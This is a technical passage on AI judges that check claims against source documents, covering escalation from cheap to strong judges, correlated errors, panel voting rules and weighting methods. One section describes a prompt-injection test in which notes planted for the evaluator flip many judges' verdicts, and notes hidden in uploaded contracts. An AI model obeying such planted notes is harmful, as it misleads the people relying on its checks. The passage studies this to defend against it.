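Only some of this evidence involves supplied documents, mainly the results on HaluEval, which gives each question a short text as evidence, a correct answer and an invented one. On 3,000 of these answers, Jev was right on 87.3% and Astra on 88.4%. They passed similar shares of the invented answers, 19.9% for Jev and 20.4% for Astra, but Jev wrongly rejected 5.6% of the correct ones and Astra 2.9%. In do Rosario and Atef's sample, by contrast, Jev missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, so a user can't assume that the cheap judge will be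 the lenient one. Checking HaluEval answers is also easier than checking answers about a contract, since only 129 of the 3,000 are longer than twenty words. On 400 summaries of documents, neither Jev nor GPT-5.4 did well, agreeing with 69.8% and 69.3% of the human labels respectively.

The large deficits in code, mathematics and logic come from preference pairs, where the judge picks the better of two replies and usually has no source document. The distinction between looking up a claim and reasoning about it probably applies to documents too. A judge can check "Retries count towards the limit" against one line of the specification, but it has to work out whether three keys allow 300 requests, or whether an exception thirty pages later overrides a general rule. A pipeline could send claims that need this kind of reasoning straight to the strong judge, regardless of the cheap judge's confidence.

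Long contexts are another weakness. Subramanian (2026) tested fourteen decision models, including a newer version of Jev, in the Scale AI study *To Jev or Not to Jev*. On preference pairs with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, the best decision model scored 70.8%, while GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 81.3%.

The tests of escalation with a threshold fixed in advance also used preference pairs. Li and colleagues used 96 pairs to choose a threshold of 90%, then applied it to 1,610 new ones. The pipeline escalated 31.5% of the new pairs and was right on 93.4% overall, compared with 92.5% for Astra alone. It cost 41% as much as Astra alone. Most of these pairs were easy for Jev. On the 270 from JudgeBench, a collection of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the pipeline escalated 65%, scored 0.7 points below Astra and cost two thirds as much. With GPT-5.6 Sol as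 the strong judge, the same procedure gave a threshold of 70%, and the pipeline lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues then tried the stricter lower-bound rule on 570 pairs from two new sources on which Jev was weak. The pipeline matched Astra's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and so saved only a quarter of the cost. This is reassuring about the rule's safety, because it sent more pairs to Astra when the cheap judge was poor. No equivalent test exists for answers checked against evidence. On HaluEval, a 90% threshold escalated 17% of the answers and kept nearly all of Astra's accuracy at a fifth of its fee, but Li and colleagues calculated this on answers they had already analysed.

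A fixed threshold can fail badly when the labelled items are easier than the later ones. Subramanian set thresholds on 30% of each benchmark and tested them on the rest, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the strong judge. On pairs that test how well a reply follows instructions, the pipeline with Jev as the first judge escalated 10% of items and scored 90.7%, a point below Opus alone. On another benchmark, the chosen threshold escalated no items. Subramanian chose the thresholds using only average accuracy on the labelled items, a rule much like the one that often failed in Li and colleagues' simulation.

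### Confident errors that other judges repeat

The pipeline never escalates an error that the cheap judge is confident about. According to Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, asking another model would rarely help. They took Jev's twelve most confident errors on each of seven sets of human ratings, 84 errors in total, and looked up the verdicts of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the same items. In 242 of 252 cases (96%), the language model gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have matched. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% matched, compared with 48% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors.

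If document claims behave the same way, neither escalation nor a panel will catch these errors, because the pipeline accepts them and the panel votes for them. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested both arrangements on their own data. Even when they chose the threshold after seeing the right answers, no pipeline that started with Jev and escalated to one of these three models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. No panel was reliably better than its most accurate member.

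Do Rosario and Atef seem to find the opposite, and they use the judges' different errors to explain why combining the two could pay.

| Outcome on 495 claims | Claims |
|---|---|
| Both judges right | 354 |
| Only Jev right | 41 |
| Only Astra right | 34 |
| Both wrong | 66 |

But Astra was also wrong on 66 of the 100 claims that Jev got wrong. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only about 22. The correlation between their errors is 0.54, so together they are worth about 1.3 independent votes. Of the 46 unsupported claims that Jev accepted, Astra accepted 24.

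Much of the remaining gap between 66% and 96% probably comes from which errors each study counts. Rao and Callison-Burch's 96% covers only the most confident errors, while do Rosario and Atef count all of them. Confidence made a large difference in Li and colleagues' data. On the 2,332 items where Jev reported 100% confidence, it was wrong about 50 times, and Astra, the stronger judge, was right or wrong along with Jev on all but two items. Where Jev's confidence was below 60%, Astra was right on 63 of the 96 items that Jev got wrong. Astra therefore corrected many of the errors Jev was unsure about but repeated nearly all of those it was certain about. Skipping the second opinion on the most confident verdicts would save money and change almost nothing, but some unsupported claims could still get through because a strong judge would have made the remaining errors too.

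The tasks also differ, because Rao and Callison-Burch's seven sets contain essays, dialogue replies and chatbot answers, which people had mostly rated on ordered scales. The answer counted as correct was usually the rounded average of several ratings. On the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Jev and the three language models also gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven sets, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Checking a claim about a contract leaves less room for such conventions, although an instruction to fail "materially" incomplete claims leaves some.

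Wrong labels also exaggerate the overlap between judges' errors, as ambiguous labels did in Kohli's study. A member of Li's team re-examined disputed HaluEval answers without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. The evidence didn't support the labels on 24 of the 26 answers that both Jev and Astra had apparently misjudged.

For a user with a contract, the most useful figure would be how often a strong judge repeats a cheap judge's confident misses on long documents. The results from do Rosario and Atef offer a hint, but from shorter texts. When the pipeline kept only the 35% of verdicts that Jev was most confident about, it missed one fewer unsupported claim than Astra alone, so Astra would have caught no more than Jev on those claims.

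### Delay, confidentiality and text addressed to the judge

Jev is much faster and cheaper than Astra, a frontier model. On Li and colleagues' timed sample of 120 judgments, Jev took a median of 0.15 seconds and cost $0.044 per thousand judgments, while Astra took 1.89 seconds and cost $12.18. In a live run of the pipeline on preference pairs, accepted verdicts took 0.18 seconds and escalated ones took 2.50 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for Astra alone.

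The speed gain shrinks when a user is waiting for a whole answer. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, the pipeline checks them at the same time, and each has an independent 30% chance of escalation. At least one claim will go to the strong judge 97% of the time, and the user will then wait slightly longer than with the strong judge alone. A panel of judges also has to wait for its slowest member. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters when the pipeline is checking a finished conversation.

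Confidentiality may matter more, because every outside provider that runs a judge receives the text to be checked. A single judge requires one such provider, escalation usually requires two, and a panel of models from three developers requires three, each with its own terms on storing and using the text. With escalation, the pipeline can limit what the second provider receives by sending only the passages for the escalated claims. If it sends the whole contract with each claim, the second provider receives the full text as soon as one claim is escalated.

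Users can avoid some of this by running the cheap judge on their own hardware. Li and colleagues report that the best of 21 decision models with downloadable weights now matches Jev's accuracy. The leading ones are large, though. Subramanian estimates that one model with 28 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes of memory. A much smaller one, Kev-4B, runs on a laptop in under a second but chose the better reply on only 66.6% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 82.3% for the newer Jev.

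Some cheap judges are also easy to mislead. Subramanian took preference pairs and added a note to the worse reply, addressed to the evaluator, with the claim that the reply had been verified and deserved the better rating. Every judge had instructions to ignore such claims. For five of the fourteen decision models, the note reversed at most 4.7% of previously correct verdicts, about as few as for the large language models. For the other nine, it reversed 17% to 49%, with 23% for Jev. Low cost alone doesn't explain the weakness, since the five resistant models are also decision models. Small size may contribute, since the note reversed 77% of the correct verdicts of a language model with 4 billion parameters.

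In a document check, such a note could come from the other party to a contract, hidden in the uploaded file. If the note also made the cheap judge confident, the claim would never reach the strong judge, which might have ignored the note. Narrower questions make these notes less effective. When Subramanian had Jev judge each reply separately against a checklist, the note reversed only 4.9% of its correct verdicts. Splitting an answer into claims may give similar protection against notes in the answer, but not against notes in the source passages. Anyone who checks documents from an outside party should test a cheap judge on passages with a few such notes planted in them before relying on it.

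## Does the way verdicts are combined matter?

A panel of three judges will sometimes split two to one, so the pipeline needs a rule for combining their verdicts into a single result. The simplest rules flag a claim if any judge flags it, if most judges do, or only if all of them do. More elaborate rules give some judges more weight, or account for mistakes that judges share.

### Counting flags

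Suppose that three judges err independently and that each misses 20% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, like the judge in the 1,000-claim example.

- **Any judge flags.** The panel misses an unsupported claim only if all three judges miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. It passes a supported claim only if all three pass it, so it raises false alarms on 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.
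- **A majority flags.** The panel misses a claim if exactly two judges miss it (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or all three do (0.8%), which makes 10.4%. The same sum for false alarms is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.
- **All judges flag.** One miss is enough to pass an unsupported claim, so the panel misses 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. It raises a false alarm only if all three judges do, which happens 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time.

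With 50 unsupported claims in 1,000, the rules give very different reports:

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| Any of three | 0.4 | 257 | 307 | 16% |
| Majority of three | 5 | 27 | 71 | 63% |
| All three | 24 | 1 | 27 | 96% |

Only the majority rule produces both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single judge. Switching from a majority to "any judge" avoids about 5 misses but adds 231 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if one miss does at least 48 times as much harm as one false alarm.

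These figures assume that judges make errors independently, which real judges don't. The next table uses the beta-binomial model from the earlier example of correlated judges. Each cell shows the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 0.8% / 27.1% | 6.8% / 19.0% | 15.3% / 12.8% | 20% / 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% / 2.8% | 17.5% / 8.1% | 19.8% / 9.8% | 20% / 10% |
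| All three | 48.8% / 0.1% | 35.6% / 2.8% | 24.9% / 7.4% | 20% / 10% |

With a correlation of 1, the judges always agree, so every rule gives the same result as a single judge. A correlation of 0.4 is close to what Kohli measured among nine judges. At 0.4, the majority rule would produce about 9 misses and 77 false alarms in the 1,000-claim example, compared with 10 and 95 for one judge, which is a small improvement for three times the cost. The choice between "any" and "all" still matters a good deal, because "any" would produce 3 misses and 181 false alarms, while "all" would produce 18 misses and 27 false alarms.

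Changing one judge's instructions can often produce a similar shift. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* attributes much of the disagreement among its three judges to strictness. GPT-5.4 and Claude most often agreed that an assertion passed, and Gemini was the strictest of the three. If judges differed only in strictness, the strictest would flag everything the others flagged and more. "Any judge flags" would then reproduce the strictest judge's verdicts, the majority would reproduce the middle judge's, and "all judges flag" would reproduce the most lenient judge's. A panel is worth its cost only if its judges also differ in the kinds of problems they detect.

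The "any judge" rule suits work where a false alarm does almost no harm. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMDB*, used it to clean a collection of more than 60,000 claims about databases that GPT-5 had written. Three judges, from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral, checked each claim, with instructions to answer "no" when unsure, and one objection was enough to discard it. The panel discarded about 14% of the claims. In a test on 150 claims with human labels, it caught all four that people considered faulty, though a panel that catches only half of faulty claims would still catch all four one time in sixteen. If the test was representative, about four in five of the discarded claims were fine. Losing them did little harm to the benchmark, but a person checking a contract would have had to read them all.

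Under some rules, a single bad judge can also make the whole panel useless. A judge that flags everything does this to an "any" panel, and a judge that passes everything does it to an "all" panel. A majority vote of three can survive either one, but the verdict then depends on the other two judges. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) proves that one faulty judge can bias an averaged score without limit, and proposes a more robust way of combining scores. Such faults include giving every item the same score and refusing to answer on safety grounds. A pipeline should therefore record a refusal as a missing verdict, not as a pass or a flag.

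### Weighting judges by their accuracy

A plain vote treats a judge that is right 90% of the time like one that is right 70% of the time. The standard correction gives a judge with accuracy p the weight

w = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

the logarithm of its odds of being right. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If a judge is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, its "supported" verdict multiplies the odds that the claim is supported by p ÷ (1 − p), and its "unsupported" verdict divides them by the same number. For judges that err independently, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add.

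The earlier panel, with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, gets weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker judges' combined weight of 1.69 is less than 2.20, so the strong judge always decides the verdict. The weighted vote is right on 90% of claims, compared with 87% for a plain majority.

The pipeline could have got the same result by using the strong judge alone. With three judges and yes-or-no verdicts, weights that favour neither answer can work in only two ways, apart from exact ties. Either one judge outweighs the other two and decides every claim, or any two judges outvote the third, which is a plain majority. Finer weights make a difference only with more judges, or with judges that return probabilities.

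The weights also need good estimates of accuracy, which a few labelled claims can't provide. Li shrinks the weights to allow for this. A judge that was right on c of n labelled items gets the weight ln((c + 1) ÷ (n − c + 1)). After 9 right verdicts out of 10, the weight is 1.61 instead of the plain formula's 2.20. A judge with no labelled items gets a weight of zero.

Averaging judges' probabilities keeps information that a majority vote discards. If two judges give a claim a 55% chance of being supported and a third gives it 2%, the claim passes a majority vote but fails on the average, which is 37%. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, measured this effect with nine small language models that answered 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice. A plain vote was 63.0% accurate, while averaging the models' answer distributions raised accuracy to 71.4%.

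A system can also use judges' confidence to choose which of them to consult. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five decision models on 9,852 samples from six datasets. Consulting them in sequence according to their confidence made detection more accurate, without a frontier model at the end of the sequence.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A user with a new contract has no labelled claims from which to compute weights. Dawid–Skene, a statistical method from 1979, estimates the judges' accuracy from their verdicts alone:

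1. Take the majority verdict on each claim as a provisional answer.
2. Work out each judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate against these provisional answers.
3. Use the rates to weight the votes, which gives each claim a new probability of being supported.
4. Repeat the last two steps with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The accuracies of three independent judges can be calculated from how often each pair agrees, provided each judge is better than chance and equally accurate on both kinds of claim. If judges i and j have accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ and agree on a share a of claims, then 2a − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1). For example, if the accuracies are 90%, 70% and 70%, the strong judge agrees with each weak judge on 66% of claims, and the weak judges agree with each other on 58%. Working back from these shares, the strong judge's accuracy p satisfies (2p − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 ÷ 0.16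 = 0.64, so p = 90%.

Shared errors can reverse the result. Suppose the two weak judges are still right on 70% of claims each, but their errors have a correlation of 0.38, so they agree on 74% of claims. The same calculation now estimates the weak judges' accuracy at 85% and the strong judge's at only 73%. The weak judges would therefore outvote the strong one, and the pipeline would be right on about 80% of claims, compared with 90% for the strong judge alone. The method treats agreement caused by shared errors as evidence of accuracy, and users can't detect this from the verdicts.

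The published gains from weighting votes vary with how unequal the judges are. In Rozza and colleagues' test with one answer per model, a plain vote was 63.0% accurate. Weights estimated without labels raised this to 72.3%, and weights from labelled questions did only slightly better, at 73.0%. Both fell short of the best single model, which scored 75.0%. When the method also used the models' distributions of answers, it reached 76.9%. Most of its lead over the best model came from school mathematics problems, on which that model was relatively weak. The models were answering questions rather than judging claims, so these figures are only a rough guide to how weighting would affect a panel of judges.

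Small sets of claims are also a problem. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combined ratings of summaries, dialogue replies and translations from panels of five judges. With 50 items, Dawid–Skene agreed less well with human ratings than a plain average on all three kinds of text. With every available item, between 360 and 19,725, it did slightly better than the average. Dawid–Skene has far fewer numbers to estimate with yes-or-no verdicts than with rating scales, so it should need fewer claims in a document check. But a conversation may contain only 50 claims, with two or three unsupported, which is too few for any method to estimate a miss rate reliably.

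### Allowing for shared errors

If two judges often make the same mistake, their agreement should count for less than two votes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build this into the vote. In their fullest model, the log-odds that a claim is supported are

b + Σ aⱼvⱼ + Σ bⱼₖvⱼvₖ,

where vⱼ is 1 if judge j passes the claim and 0 otherwise. The number aⱼ is the judge's own weight, and bⱼₖ applies only when judges j and k both pass the claim. For example, if two judges have weights of 1.4 and their pair term is −1.2, two passes together add 1.6 instead of 2.8. If judges depend on each other in the same way on supported and unsupported claims, the pair terms cancel. What remains is an ordinary weighted vote with corrected weights.

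Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring dependence can be costly. In some cases, a method that assumes independence gets a fixed share of items wrong however many judges join the panel, even though each judge is better than chance. A rule that uses the dependence approaches perfect accuracy in the same cases. They then tested four rules with six judges, including two Claude models, two from Meta and one each from OpenAI and DeepSeek:

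| Rule | Relevance of a passage to a question | Toxicity of a comment | News summaries with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Same dependence on both kinds of item | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Dependence differs between the two kinds | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The gains over a plain majority vote are large, at 8 to 10 points, and most of them come from modelling the dependence between judges. On the summaries, the closest of the three tasks to claim checking, a majority vote scores 60%. That is only 10 points better than guessing, since about half the summaries were correct, and a stronger judge or a better prompt might have helped as much. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge, which is the alternative a user would consider.

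The method needs more data than most users have. On the summaries, the models learned from 1,000 unlabelled items. Three judges also give too little information to fit the fullest model, however many claims they check. That model has 13 unknowns, but three yes-or-no verdicts can form only eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. Dawid–Skene has exactly seven unknowns: a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each judge, plus the share of supported claims.

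Other studies found less benefit. Rozza and colleagues also found that their models shared wrong answers more often than independent models would, but an extension that accounted for shared errors slightly lowered accuracy. In Kohli's study of nine judges, weighting the judges and correcting for their dependence recovered little of the accuracy lost to correlation. The results of Balasubramanian and colleagues may therefore reflect their datasets and judges as much as their method.

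Ignoring shared errors does more damage to the panel's stated confidence. Rozza and colleagues' method averaged 99.1% confidence in answers that were right 76.9% of the time, because it counted repeated evidence as new. A report shouldn't show users this kind of combined probability unless someone has checked it against labelled claims.

### GauntletScore

Hobbs and Hinson ran the fullest test of a combination rule on claims with supplied documents in November 2026, using GauntletScore on all 29,320 test claims of LLM-AggreFact. Both founded and own shares in Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore. They finalized the engine before the first test claim, ran the test once and published every verdict, so anyone can recompute the score. Nobody else can repeat the run, because the code, prompts and model names are secret.

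GauntletScore uses three "readers" from three providers. Readers A and B are decision models, and Reader C is a more expensive frontier model. The engine breaks a claim into parts and asks the readers closed questions about each. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported and adjusts them after each answer, but limits how far one answer can move them. Evidence with a common origin counts once. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it. Reader C checks every claim unless A and B are both highly confident that it is supported, and a weighted vote settles disagreements.

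GauntletScore scored 79.51% balanced accuracy (95% interval 78.47% to 80.53%), about the same as the 79.45% for Nimble-v4-max, a single decision model and the best system on the public leaderboard. On the same claims, GauntletScore beat Reader A alone by 1.66 points (0.80 to 2.53) and Reader B alone by 2.17 points (1.29 to 3.06). Hobbs and Hinson tested Reader C, the panel's strongest member, alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. GauntletScore led by 0.37 points on that sample, but the interval was −0.66 to 1.37, so there was no clear difference between the two.

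The error rates on that sample differ more than the scores. The last two columns apply them to 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 80.0% | 22.5% | 17.5% | 11 | 166 |
| Reader A | 78.7% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 16 | 100 |
| Reader B | 77.8% | 33.4% | 11.0% | 17 | 105 |
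| Reader C | 79.6% | 20.5% | 20.3% | 10 | 193 |

The engine's false-alarm rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than Reader C's, but it missed unsupported claims at a rate 2.0 points higher. Both differences are larger than chance would explain. They arise because two readers must agree on a contradiction, so Reader C cannot flag a claim alone. In the 1,000-claim example, this rule removes about 27 false alarms and adds one miss. That trade is worthwhile for most documents, but not where a single missed error could cause serious harm.

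The engine is stricter than Readers A and B, and voting explains only part of its lead. Without one dataset of news summaries, its leads over them fall to 0.90 and 1.32 points. On that dataset, the engine was right on 15 claims that Reader A got wrong. Eight of these depended on reading a long summary one sentence at a time, whereas Reader A judged each claim whole in a single reading. Giving Reader A the same separate parts to check would test the voting rule more fairly.

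Splitting claims sometimes made the results worse. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, the engine accepted 71% of the supported claims, while Reader A accepted 88%. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents examine 16 of the supported claims that the engine rejected. Readers A and B had both been right on the same nine of these when they read each claim whole. A simple majority of the readers' verdicts would have accepted those nine, which the more elaborate rule rejected.

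The weaker readers did not make the panel worse here, although they did in some earlier comparisons. Readers A and B together overruled Reader C on only 175 claims and were right on 144 of them. But the engine still used Reader C on about 80% of the claims, so it saved at most a fifth of that reader's calls while adding calls to two other models. The extra calls give a user a record of each reader's answers and somewhat fewer false alarms, but no demonstrated gain in balanced accuracy over Reader C.

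### Testing whether a panel will help

A panel may not beat its best member, so it would be useful to predict whether it will before paying for it. RAIM (Onofri and Di Pietro, 2026) includes a test for this. According to Hobbs and Hinson's account, RAIM combines ten open-weight judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters and uses their outputs to predict whether the panel will outperform the best of them. A logistic regression sets each judge's weight. Onofri and Di Pietro fit it on some of the data and apply it to the rest, so no item influences its own score.

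On eight benchmarks that test whether answers are faithful to a source, RAIM scored about 2.9 points of balanced accuracy below a frontier judge, at about 1/64 of the price. At that ratio, checking 200,000 claims would cost about $28 instead of $1,786. Someone checking a single contract would save little and would have to run ten models, but the documents could stay on the user's own machines.

A simpler test needs labels but no statistical model. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) studies judges for a system that turns questions into database queries, and it recommends two checks before adding a judge. The judge should agree with human labels from the user's own field clearly more often than chance, and when it disagrees with the other judges, each side should be right some of the time. One pair of judges disagreed on 154 cases, and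 GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142 of them, so the other judge added almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini and a Qwen model disagreed on 19 cases, with one right on 12 and the other on 7. The second check takes little work, because a person has to label only the cases where the judges differ. Nineteen cases is a small sample, though, and the same two judges might split differently on another document.

### Should judges see each other's verdicts?

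Judges on most panels work separately. If one could read another's verdict first, it might adopt that verdict, and the panel would move towards the right-hand column of the correlation table, where three judges are no better than one. An early, confident mistake would do the most harm. But judges that work separately can't correct each other's oversights. If only one of them finds the exception thirty pages after the general rate limit, the other two will outvote it, although being shown the exception would probably have changed their verdicts.

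*VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) gives some evidence that exchanging arguments improves verdicts. Kalra and Tang's company, Haize Labs, makes the software they tested. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each of two replies in four calls, then read the arguments and chose a reply in a fifth. This method scored 63.55%, against 56.57% for GPT-4o alone. However, it used five calls, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.29% without any arguments. All the arguments also came from one model, so the test is better evidence for considering both sides than for using different judges.

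Kalra and Tang's result on document claims is harder to interpret. They had GPT-4o judge each claim, explain its verdict and then review its own judgment. They ran this three times and kept the highest score. On ExpertQA, one of the LLM-AggreFact datasets, they report an "accuracy" of 79.17%, compared with 64.67% for GPT-4o on the leaderboard. But the leaderboard uses balanced accuracy, so the two figures aren't comparable if 79.17% is plain accuracy. A judge that passed every claim would have a plain accuracy of 80%, because 80% of the test claims are supported. Keeping the highest of three scores would also make passes more likely, if a high score means "supported".

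In a document check, judges could share evidence without sharing verdicts. Each judge would first give a verdict and cite a passage. If the judges disagreed about a claim, the pipeline would show all of them every cited passage, without the verdicts or the names of the judges, and ask again. All three judges would then see the exception, and hiding the verdicts should make them less likely to copy one another. The pipeline should keep the original verdicts, because the first disagreement is useful to a human reviewer.

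### What agreement and disagreement tell a human reviewer

Reviewers can use the number of flags on each claim to decide which claims to check first. The next table uses the earlier example, in which three judges each miss 20% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 10% of supported ones, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. It shows how many claims would receive each number of flags and what share of those claims would be unsupported.

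| Judges that flag the claim | Claims, independent errors | Of these, unsupported | Claims, correlation 0.4 | Of these, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 96% | 59 | 55% |
| 2 | 45 | 43% | 60 | 15% |
| 1 | 236 | 2% | 109 | 5% |
| 0 | 693 | 0.06% | 773 | 0.4% |

When the judges' errors are correlated, even a unanimous flag is right only slightly more than half the time, because the judges share false alarms as well as misses. The reviewer should still start with the unanimous flags, because those 59 claims include 32 of the 50 unsupported ones, while the 168 disputed claims include 14. About three more unsupported claims have no flags at all, so checking where the judges disagree won't find them.

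Measurements on real panels also find that agreement between judges is evidence that a verdict is correct, though the strength of that evidence varies. In GauntletScore's test, Readers A and B were both highly confident that 5,911 claims were supported, and they were right on 98.7% of them. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which grades how AI agents handle risky actions, had five judges label 243 samples. The judges were unanimous on 86 and matched the reference label on 97.7% of these. On the 140 samples decided by a majority, the best single judge matched the reference label 60.7% of the time and the worst 44.3%. Unanimity was a weaker sign of correctness among Kohli's nine judges.

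Letting the supposedly best judge settle disputes is therefore risky. In the database-query study, people labelled 96 cases on which Claude Opus and a Qwen model disagreed. Qwen was right on 57 and Opus on 39, a difference that could be due to chance. The study instead recommends accepting unanimous verdicts from at least three competent judges and giving the rest to a person. With this rule, the judges decided 89.7% of the cases and had a kappa of 0.788 with human labels, compared with 0.731 for a rule that decided every case. The improvement comes from leaving out the hard cases, so it depends on a person reading the other 10.3%.

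The reviewer also needs to know what the judges disagreed about. If a strict judge flags "the limit is 100 per minute" for omitting "per key" and two lenient judges pass it, all three probably interpreted the line the same way but applied different standards. The programmer can decide once whether such omissions matter and apply that decision to every similar flag. A disagreement is more urgent when the judges cite different passages, because one may have found an exception the others missed.

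## Does what the judge reads matter more than which judge reads it?

Panels, single judges and escalation differ in which models read a claim. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) kept the judge the same and changed what it read. They conclude that what a judge reads limits it more than its ability does. This is clearly true of a judge that has no source documents. Once every judge has them, the choice of judge seems to matter about as much as the choice of passages.

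In one example, a user asks an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and answers that it can't determine the cost from them. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also read the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The answer is a claim about the passages, so no judge can check it without reading them.

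### The same judge with and without the source

The study uses seven public datasets, which cover question answering, dialogue, summaries, translation, claim checking, instruction following and arithmetic. Each item includes material that the output had to be consistent with, such as an article or a list of instructions. Human labels or a program determined whether it was. The same judge assessed each item twice under the same prompt, once with the material and once without.

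Before the runs, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 predictions containing 83 clauses, most of them with a numerical target. Of the 81 clauses they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met their targets. They stored the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm that the predictions came before the runs. The gap between judging with and without the source appeared across several datasets and judges, but many of the more detailed results come from one run with one judge.

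In the test closest to a document check, which used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, three judges had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no judge without the documents came within 18 points of the weakest judge with them. For Gemini, the documents cut false alarms from 43% to 15%, and the balanced accuracies imply that misses fell from 42% to 26%. In the 1,000-claim example, this would reduce false alarms from about 409 to 143 and misses from 21 to 13.

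A harder test on RAGTruth required the judge to quote the exact words that were wrong. Without the source, Opus had an F1 of 0.22 and Gemini 0.19. With it, Opus reached 0.48 and Gemini 0.34. Gemini with the source beat Opus without it, as the study's main claim predicts. But the choice of judge also mattered once the judges had the source. Giving Gemini the source raised F1 by about 0.14, and then switching to Opus raised it by about the same amount. Without the source, switching judges changed F1 by only 0.03.

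### How much of the source to show

Giving Gemini the wrong document caused more false alarms than giving it no document. For each error-free RAGTruth answer, it made an average of 12.4 complaints with no source, 7.5 with the true source, and 20.9 with a source of similar length from another question. The counts are high partly because Kumar and colleagues kept every complaint from any of three runs. Irrelevant documents did less harm when the true source was also there. Adding two, five and ten of them lowered the share of marked errors that Gemini found from 92.3% to 90.3%, 88.7% and 87.3%. A search that returns some useless passages along with the right one is therefore much safer than one that returns only the wrong section.

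A second test on 166 answers varied how much of the source the judge saw and in what form.

| What the judge read | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The full source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The three sentences nearest each claim (11% of the source) | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| The source without those sentences | 87.0% | nearly three times as many as with the full source |
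| The full source with numbered sentences, and a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |

Judges shown only the nearest sentences had 98% of the recall (the share of errors found) that they had with the full source. This is weaker evidence that those sentences matter than it seems, because judges shown the rest of the source without them still had 94%. A judge that can't find support for a claim tends to complain about it, so it finds many of the errors anyway. False alarms are better evidence, since removing the nearest sentences nearly tripled them. Showing only those sentences raised false alarms slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed its target. That difference may be chance, because only 33 answers were error-free and the rates correspond to about 111 and 123 complaints.

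The shares of errors found also depend on a small language model, which decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. In a larger RAGTruth test, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% when the model did the matching. Under a stricter rule, however, the judge found 95% without the source and 92% with it. The false-alarm counts don't depend on the matching, because every complaint about an error-free answer is false.

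Telling the judge exactly what counts as an error removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, more than any other change to the judge's input. Asking it to restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy on summaries from 70.0% to 66.5%.

When the source is available, a small entailment model, which only estimates whether one statement follows from another, could sometimes replace the language model as judge. Kumar and colleagues combined such a model's comparisons into a graph of claims and evidence. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this method found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it treated paraphrased claims as unsupported. On another set of summaries, it flagged 96% of the faulty ones and 92% of the correct ones. The method may suit answers that repeat a specification's wording, but most conversations involve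 paraphrasing.

### Required citations

In the table above, numbering sentences and requiring citations cut false alarms by about a seventh, with almost no drop in errors found. A document check can't require a citation for every flag, though, because a claim the document doesn't address has no sentence to cite. The pipeline should require a citation for "supported" and "contradicted" verdicts and accept "not addressed" without one.

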